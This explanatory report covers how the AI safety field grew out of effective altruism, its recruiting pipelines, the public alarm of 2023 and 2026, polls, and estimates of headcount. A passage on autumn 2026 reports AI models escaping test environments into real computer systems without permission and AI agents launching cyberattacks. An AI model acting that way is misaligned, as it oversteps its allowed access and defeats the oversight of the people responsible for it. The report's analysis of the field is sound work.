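# The mainstreaming of AI safety and the entry of people from outside effective altruism, including civil servants

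## What was the AI safety field, and how did effective altruism shape it?

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially catastrophe or a loss of human control. Until about 2023, most people who worked on it came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, or through the rationalist community, an overlapping network around the web forum LessWrong. Since then, concern about AI risk has spread to the public, governments, universities and the press, a process usually called mainstreaming, and officials, lawyers, security specialists, academics and campaigners have joined the field.

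People disagree about what "AI safety" covers. On the simplest account, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*, the field includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce the harms of AI systems. They find this hard to reconcile with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk, which is often narrower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which sorted 69,290 conference papers by subject, used "safety" for work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It classed work on discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions as "AI ethics". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "alignment" more narrowly still, for the technical problem of keeping a very capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with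 human values. Effective altruism's money and people mostly went into the narrower safety field focused on catastrophic risks.

EA is linked to AI by the idea of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. EA's early causes included malaria nets and deworming, where a donor can compare how much good each pound does. By the same arithmetic, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, about 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and vastly more if one counts people not yet born, as longtermists do. Anyone who accepts this, and who thinks advanced AI could plausibly kill everyone, will see the tiny, neglected field of AI safety research as a very good place to send money. But the one-in-a-million figure is uncertain, because nobody can measure how much a given project lowers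 the probability of extinction.

### The early field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, and a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is a publication about AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.)

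The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry an academic form. In a 2003 paper, he popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears no malice towards anyone, but it consumes every resource it can reach, including those people need to live. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. That same year, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophy into an engineering agenda with five parts, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. One part was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

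Most academics kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they had written the community off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, though it held regular workshops at the big machine-learning meetings. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of EA, "only a few dozen" people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025.

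With so few people interested, funders had a lot of influence. US federal funding agencies had little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to donors who already worried about transformative AI, and those donors very often had strong ties to EA. According to Transformer, effective altruists are a small part of global health and animal welfare work but dominate AI safety, in part because they took up the problem so early.

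### From student group to job

Donors and organisers worked to grow the field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people, which is known as field-building. A typical recruit was a student or recent graduate in computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the community, listed these disciplines on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*.

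Many people in AI safety started in a university group, either a general EA society or one devoted to AI. Members read and argued about a fairly standard set of books: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future. They also read the blogs and forums where people in the field posted their work.

People considering a career in the field could then turn to 80,000 Hours, which offered articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, introduced the charity's long profile of AI risk as a text for people who had spent some time on its website but were "otherwise unfamiliar with EA". This route therefore included people from outside the movement from early on, although the advice they got came from inside it.

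Recruits met possible mentors and employers at conferences and workshops. These meetings mattered more than they might have in a larger profession, because so much hiring depended on personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone already known than a stranger from the internet.

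After that, the recruit applied for a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term placement with training or mentoring. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. GovAI, Horizon and IAPS run programmes for people more interested in policy. A fellow who did well could hope for a job at an AI company, a research non-profit or a think tank. Some later went back to recruit the next cohort. Jake McKinnon, for instance, led Stanford's EA group before joining 80,000 Hours.

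One set of donors paid for most of this. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as examples of grantmakers that support student groups, career advice, events, fellowships and shared offices. Transformer describes the funders of MATS and ARENA, another training programme, as "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors", and reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. A recruit could go from a first reading group to a first salary without needing the approval of a funder outside this circle.

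Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path, 80,000 Hours reports. This is decent evidence that people took part in these programmes and valued them, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have done something else, since respondents were judging their own past and the survey could not reach people who had looked at the field and left. Some people in the movement also doubted the quality of the recruiting. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions".

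### The epistemic-culture paper

The best-known outside study of this system is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The five had worked together at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). A CITP talk notice paired the project with a second one on what alignment researchers do in their daily work.

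As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed that the community was tightly clustered and well placed but not mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began funding it heavily through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to see what effect the money would have. The team started from the fund's grants and looked at who was doing the work. Their study describes the community's practices qualitatively, without surveying or counting its members. Its central term is "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The five researchers argue that the overlapping circles around EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one such community.

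They examine four sites: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting (chiefly of when AI will reach given levels of ability), safety research (much of it posted on forums without peer review), and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer reports that prospective members must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Researchers who want to be heard therefore have to join the conversation on the community's terms, and the next recruits read the resulting posts. Forecasts of imminent human-level AI also give researchers a reason to skip slower forms of review. When Krueger asked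 researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Navaie offers a little independent support. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. However, only one person coded the papers, there was no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, and the true share of independently checked alignment papers could be as high as about 28%.

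The paper starts from an EA donor's grants, which lead to people with links to EA and cannot show how much safety work went on elsewhere. It also largely leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so a reader cannot tell whether AI safety was unusually closed or just young and small. Specialists in other fields also hire their friends and marry their colleagues, and machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review, because review is slow and often bad.

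The word "coherent" is also open to doubt. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts in the field and finds it "more split on many important questions" than an outsider might infer, with more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main risk. This weakens the claim of coherence less than it seems to, because people can share values and methods and still reach different conclusions. But it is evidence against reading "coherent" to mean that the community gives its members a single doctrine.

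The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors "did the peer review process with each other", as co-editor Jenna Burrell explained in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast discussion. The issue gathered work that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and earlier reviewers of some of the papers had complained of too much generalising about people. The paper faults a community for checking its own work, and it would itself have benefited from stricter outside reviewers.

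A belief can spread through friends and grants and still be true, so none of this settles whether the community is right about AI. The paper is also dated, because it describes a community small enough for members to more or less know one another by name. Silva applies the same term, "epistemic community", to a field that grew from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or 2,182 papers over the six years. It is unlikely that all their authors came up through the same forums, but a classification of abstracts cannot show how many did.

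### Profession and community ties

Discussions of who works on AI safety often conflate a person's profession with their ties to EA. A civil servant, for example, may have run an EA group at university, while an AI researcher with twenty years in the subject may never have read LessWrong, the rationalist forum. The outsiders who matter for the field's widening are those who entered by a route other than EA or the rationalist community, whatever their job.

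Paul Christiano is a government official by profession but is also near the centre of the AI safety community. Transformer gives Christiano's post as head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in the field, used to work at OpenAI, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

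People's ties to effective altruism also vary in strength. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as "just a grant". Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who liked the community but said they didn't agree with all its ideas. Émile Torres, who took part in the same discussion, spent ten years in these movements, worked on AI safety, and is now one of their fiercest critics. The professors would count as part of EA if the measure were funding, as would Torres if it were past membership.

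Surveys that ask people directly about their ties to EA will undercount those ties if it is at all common for people not to disclose them. Ahmed and colleagues had seen forum users suggest not mentioning a project's connection to EA.

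## How did AI risk become a mainstream concern?

Public attention to AI risk rose in two big waves, in 2023 and in the second half of 2026. In 2023, famous scientists endorsed a worry that most of their colleagues had ignored, and governments began to act on it. In 2026, the worry reached a mass audience. Both waves gave people outside effective altruism new reasons to join the field and new places to work in it, but there is little evidence of how many joined because of them.

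### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fortune (2023) reported that over 1,000 experts signed it, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away and was now revising that estimate down.

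Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Britain also set up the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

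The March letter did not lead to a pause. The names on the two documents mattered more for recruitment than the demands in them. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. A graduate student could now tell a sceptical supervisor that the worry came from researchers whose papers the supervisor taught. There was still no consensus, and Yann LeCun, who shared the award, publicly rejected the idea that AI threatened human existence.

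In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for a long time it was easier to play down colleagues' arguments about AI risk than to accept that his life's work could do harm. Then ChatGPT came out, and "the cognitive dissonance became too much". If this is right, the technology itself did more to persuade Bengio than any outreach by people already worried about it. But this is one person's memory, written down more than three years later in a text meant to persuade other researchers to follow his example.

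The older community did help to bring the wave about, since both documents came from non-profits that already belonged to the field.

### A forecast from inside the movement

In mid-2023, a contributor to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, predicted that EA would lose relative influence over AI safety as newcomers entered the field. A year earlier, anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would probably have dealt with EA or a neighbouring community, or at least known of them. The contributor expected that by the following year such a person could go to governments, think tanks or universities instead. The contributor guessed that the change was good on balance, because governments can pass laws, fund a lot of research and negotiate treaties, and EA organisations cannot.

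The post set out three ways in which the community might respond:

- Gatekeeping: members who feel that events have proved them right become defensive when outsiders ask questions or offer to collaborate.
- Business as usual: the community carries on as before, the newcomers take their lead from people like Hinton, and the two groups split.
- Active welcome: some members give up part of their own research to get to know the newcomers, explain existing work to them and steer them towards existential risk.

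The contributor thought the community should actively welcome newcomers, and soon. A new academic lab's first research agenda is much easier to influence than one it has followed for years, and the community's influence might already be at its peak. But the contributor did not expect enough of this to happen by default. Some members thought nobody else could do the work as well. Others had spent years hearing that their concerns were science fiction, and might not feel like helping the people who had said so.

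The contributor also acknowledged in the post that the surge of interest might fade, that the public might polarise over existential risk, and that influence might be closer to zero-sum than the argument assumed. They also admitted that they were not especially close to the alignment community.

The interest has lasted for more than three years. The forecast about influence has held up for public debate, where the most prominent voices are now eminent scientists and current and former employees of AI companies. On 23 September 2026 Bengio published *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which described AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. Three weeks later, Hinton, Bengio and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international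 AI regulator*.

The forecast looks much weaker for money and training. All of Coefficient Giving's $205 million for transformative AI came after the post appeared, and much of the usual route into the field still depends on donors of this kind. EA has therefore kept much of its influence over who gets trained, even though it has lost its near-monopoly on explaining the problem. Someone might first hear about AI risk from Hinton on television and then learn about it on a course that EA-aligned donors pay for.

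The wider AI safety field has not fully separated from EA either. Bengio had little need of EA's help to get attention, yet he published the October 2026 appeal in Transformer, which Coefficient funds. This is more consistent with EA actively welcoming outsiders than with it carrying on as usual, although dealings between prominent people are little evidence of how the community treats an unknown applicant.

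The post suggested that the expression "P(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, might be best kept within the community. That advice seems odd now, since such an estimate was widely reported in the news in September 2026.

### The autumn of 2026

AI safety was gaining ground in politics by May 2026. That month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported that the subject had rapidly become more visible in Washington after the release of two models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and that American and Chinese leaders had just discussed it in Beijing. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading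 AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report that MPR News carried as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it was hard to accuse him of trying to raise the value of the company's shares.

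Other people had said much the same before, to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg compares three resignation posts:

| Who resigned | From | When | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

These are counts of views, not people. One person can be counted several times, and many will have scrolled past. But the gap is far too big for this to explain.

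Lichtenberg offers two explanations for it. One is that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with extinction. In one survey, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. So by September, a warning about AI companies had a ready audience. The other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

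It isn't much evidence about recruitment either, because a person whose main grievance is an electricity bill may share a post about extinction without any thought of changing career. The reaction among people better placed to judge is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of extinction within a decade. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

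Press coverage went beyond the resignation. Within a week TIME had published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), about the alarm inside the industry. By 26 September NPR had published McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the competing camps.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon also urged other researchers at AI companies to think about whether to stay. On 8 October Bengio went further and told those who truly prioritised safety that it was time to leave. He conceded that staff inside the companies have more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. One place they could go was Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

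Following this advice will not always make the field bigger. Someone who moves from Anthropic's safety team to LawZero was already working on AI safety, but an engineer who leaves a team that makes models more capable and starts safety work elsewhere is a new entrant.

### What the polls found

The main American polls came out within a few weeks of Coxon's resignation. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too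 fast* (Labow, 2026). The question was about pace, which people can dislike because of jobs, schools or power bills.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% of Americans "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which together make the 73% in its headline. The wording makes it easy to agree, since someone can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, the loss-of-control worry most particular to the older AI safety community.

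In the same poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

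The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac figures can't show how much of this is due to Coxon, because neither comes with an earlier result for the same question. Quinnipiac's one comparison over time is on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% thought it would, little changed from March. A viral warning about extinction may not affect what people think of AI in their own lives, but this result is at least a reason to doubt that opinion about AI in general changed greatly in September.

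Polls by the company YouGov cover a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This is roughly the polarisation that the EA Forum contributor had worried about. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a separate poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The split is far from complete, since most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast. But if it widens, the field may find it harder to recruit conservatives.

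### How attention produces entrants

Attention can bring people into AI safety in several ways, and they work at different speeds and on different people.

Most obviously, people hear about the problem. This can happen overnight, but very few of them go on to do anything about it. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot, a non-profit that runs online courses on AI safety, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. If Quinnipiac's 73% holds for all adults in the United States, more than 190 million Americans are worried, or over 60,000 for every full-time worker in the world. Most of them can't be staying out of the field simply because they don't know about the problem.

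Hinton and Bengio also made the work respectable. This mattered most to people who already knew the arguments but had something to lose by taking them seriously, such as junior academics who needed a permanent post. It became easier for them to disagree with colleagues who thought the field was fringe. This respectability probably did more than general publicity to bring in established researchers, but nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately.

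Governments create jobs that they can fill with people who have never worried about AI. A security specialist may apply because the salary is good or the work is interesting, and come to care about the risk afterwards. AISI's jobs were created this way, as a result of the political attention of 2023. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a new US task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October 2026 and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The people who write such reports may well come from outside EA.

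Universities and funders tend to follow more slowly. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving's total for transformative AI since the start of 2024. That money can pay for researchers whom no EA-aligned donor has approved. Political money has grown too. Hashim and Irwin describe committees that back pro-safety candidates as a major funding force in the 2026 midterm elections. In October, the Center for AI Safety used its *AI Safety Newsletter* to announce a new introductory course.

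New money has not reached everyone. On 25 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation, Gates wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that campaign groups remained badly underfunded and that too few people were acting. Gates used to run such a group, and the groups wrote most of their own entries in the post, so an appeal for money is unsurprising. Still, the reported shortage of people is hard to reconcile with the idea that public alarm alone leads people to work on AI safety.

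### Did more people sign up?

The best evidence would be monthly counts of applications to courses and fellowships, showing a jump after the letters of 2023 or after September 2026, but the available figures are much cruder. In 2025 BlueDot said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022, some of them in biosecurity. By November 2026 it was advertising more than 10,000 alumni, so the total had roughly doubled in a year or so. These totals don't show when the growth came, and BlueDot was also expanding its range of courses. Many of the 10,000 must have enrolled before Coxon resigned.

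BlueDot did not announce a rush of applicants in any of its blog headlines between Coxon's resignation and 11 November. This is weak evidence that there was no rush, since BlueDot could have been very busy without posting about it, and someone alarmed in September might not finish a course, let alone find a job, until well into 2027.

It is therefore an inference that particular events drew people into the field. The inference is reasonable for 2023, when governments created jobs that had not existed before and prominent scientists changed what they worked on, but it is little more than a guess for autumn 2026. The field was also growing before either wave, and more capable models, larger training budgets and a poor market for other graduate jobs could each raise applications regardless of the news.

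## How many people have entered, and by what routes?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese, who lists the organisations in the field and estimates how many people at each work on safety. Nobody seems to have published a better count. But the growth is less certain than it looks, and McAleese's method misses many of the people most likely to have come from outside effective altruism.

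### McAleese's counts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. One of its two lists covers technical research, and the other covers all other safety work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. Its 2022 totals come from McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*.

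| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The last column shows compound annual growth. The whole field grew to 2.75 times its original size in three years. The cube root of 2.75 is about 1.40, so average growth was about 40% a year.

McAleese gives lower growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. These come from curves covering 2010 to 2025, but McAleese only had current headcounts and assumed that each organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010, the year it started. This assumption overstates the field's early size and so understates its growth. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research.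 McAleese's model had about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

Under the same assumption, the technical organisations on the list that already existed in 2022 had 386 people that year, not 300. Growth from 386 to the exact 2025 total of 604 is only 16% a year, which is surely too low because it assumes that no existing organisation grew. But 26% may be too high, because the 2025 list includes older groups that McAleese had left out in 2022. The real rate for technical research was probably between the two.

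The 71% figure for other work is much less reliable. About 290 of the roughly 490 people in McAleese's table of these organisations were at places that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for all such work was 100 people. Some of these organisations will have grown, but a wider definition probably explains much of the difference. A reader commenting on the 2022 estimate went through a page listing five people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, and doubted that one of them worked on safety at all. The 2025 estimate includes 25 FTEs at the same centre. It also includes 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, though both are better known for work on how AI affects society today.

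Some of the growth is certainly real, because about 40% of the technical staff in 2025 worked at organisations that started in 2023 or later. AISI is the largest employer on the two lists together, with 50 technical and 25 other staff. The European AI Office has 50 staff and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. These three government bodies account for about one in eight people in the field, and none of them existed in 2022.

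### Who is missing from the count

McAleese estimated each organisation's size by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications, and then making what he called "an intuitive guess". The resulting count covers only people at organisations and research groups known for AI safety. It leaves out academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments, officials who handle AI risk in ministries with no safety institute, and most lawyers and security specialists who do safety work for general employers. These people are more likely than average to have come from outside EA, so the count probably understates how much the field has widened.

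McAleese's estimate may also be low for the AI companies. Readers were surprised to see only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese accepted that these figures could be underestimates, and that many other company staff might work on safety some of the time.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision. The reader argued that if each new list turns up people who had been working in the field for years, the current list is probably missing such people too. The true number of technical researchers could then be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. The argument is reasonable, but the change in method weakens it by accounting for part of the upward revision. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, which gives lower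 figures for past years than the 2025 model does.

McAleese found 45 people on Google Scholar with the subject label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This suggests that academic work on governing AI grew quickly outside the organisations that McAleese counts. However, researchers choose their own labels, and some may have adopted this one because it became fashionable. Many may also have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

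Nobody appears to have repeated the full count in 2026, but BlueDot Impact has made rougher estimates. Its *Startup studio*, from about the end of 2025, put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at around 2,000, almost twice McAleese's total from September of that year. Dewi Erwan's estimate from October 2026 was two to three thousand. BlueDot doesn't explain how it reached either figure, so comparing Erwan's estimate with McAleese's 1,100 doesn't show that the field more than doubled in a year. BlueDot's own two estimates imply growth of between zero and 50%.

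BlueDot believes the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. To reach that from 2,000, the field would have to more than double every year. If it grew 40% a year, it would have about 11,000 people by then.

### BlueDot's thousand alumni

80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. These roles are probably not the same jobs that McAleese counted. If they were, about nine in ten people in the field would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe of an organisation whose first course, in 2022, had 400 participants.

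The two figures almost certainly rest on different definitions. On a jobs site, BlueDot Impact says that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. McAleese's lists have only 155 people at the three organisations combined, whether or not they took a BlueDot course. BlueDot is probably counting everyone who took a course and now works there, including engineers and managers who don't do safety research, and McAleese probably undercounted the companies' safety teams.

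Alumni of BlueDot's biosecurity courses may also be in the total. The 80,000 Hours figure is from 2026, after several more months of growth and hiring. Some alumni must have had a job in the field, or been about to get one, before they took the course. 80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming the course made each person about 10% more likely to join, which would make BlueDot responsible for roughly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours chose the 10% figure to show that the courses would be worthwhile even if their effect were small.

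BlueDot's homepage gives another figure, that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programmes on the EA Forum, notes that BlueDot doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. It also found that only two of the 17 programmes publish a response rate for the surveys behind their results. None has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part.

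Kairos (2026) used a stricter definition and identified far fewer people, only about 80 who had gone on to full-time roles in core AI safety organisations. Kairos is a non-profit that supports university groups and runs SPAR, a part-time research programme. It used an AI agent to search for its past participants, checked each match by hand, and counted only people whose employers it considered committed to safety. Kairos is younger than BlueDot and its programmes were small until recently, which partly explains the gap. But the definitions also matter, because an alumnus in an ordinary engineering job at an AI company could easily count for BlueDot and not for Kairos.

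Adding the programmes' figures together would be even less reliable, because many entrants go through several programmes. MATS says that it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which would add about 400 people to the total. But some of them may also be counted elsewhere. Adam Kaufman, now at the non-profit Redwood Research, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student team, met a future employer at one of its retreats, and then did MATS at Redwood. The student group and MATS could each reasonably count Kaufman as a success.

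### Many more applicants than places

Applications, which indicate how many people want to enter the field, have grown faster than the field itself. In late 2025 Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold over three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by the MATS director Ryan Kidd, gives a much slower rate of 1.8-fold a year, or about sixfold over three years.

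MATS's own records help to explain the difference. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the programme received 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort (summer 2024), 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Applications grew by about 37% a year, which is rapid but far slower than a twentyfold rise in three years. Most of the twentyfold rise must therefore have come earlier, when MATS was tiny. If it had 1,454 applicants after a twentyfold rise, it would have started with about 70, or somewhat more if unfinished applications are counted.

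Application counts also include repeat applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Others will have applied to several programmes in the same year, so adding up applications across the field would count them more than once.

Applications to SPAR rose much more sharply in 2026. Kairos reports 6,000 in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. A larger share seemed weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants said that recent events had got them interested, such as the release of Claude Mythos or an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This is the most direct evidence so far that news about AI leads people to try to enter the field. However, Kairos doesn't say how many applicants gave this answer, and someone who names a recent event may have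 been thinking about AI risk for years.

BlueDot's numbers have no such jump. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says that it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. If these are single-year figures, over 5,000 of its 10,000 alumni were trained in 2025 and 2026, and its fastest growth came in 2024, well after the first wave of public alarm and well before the second.

Most applicants to AI safety programmes are rejected. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Policy programmes are similarly competitive. 80,000 Hours reports that the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month fellowship.

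Getting into a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimated that programmes would train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. If the field had 2,500 full-time workers and grew by 40% in a year, it would add 1,000 jobs. The gap between fellows and available jobs is smaller than the difference between these figures, because some fellows go back to university, some do more than one fellowship, and people who leave the field free up their posts. Even so, it would be wrong to count all 2,300 fellows as entrants.

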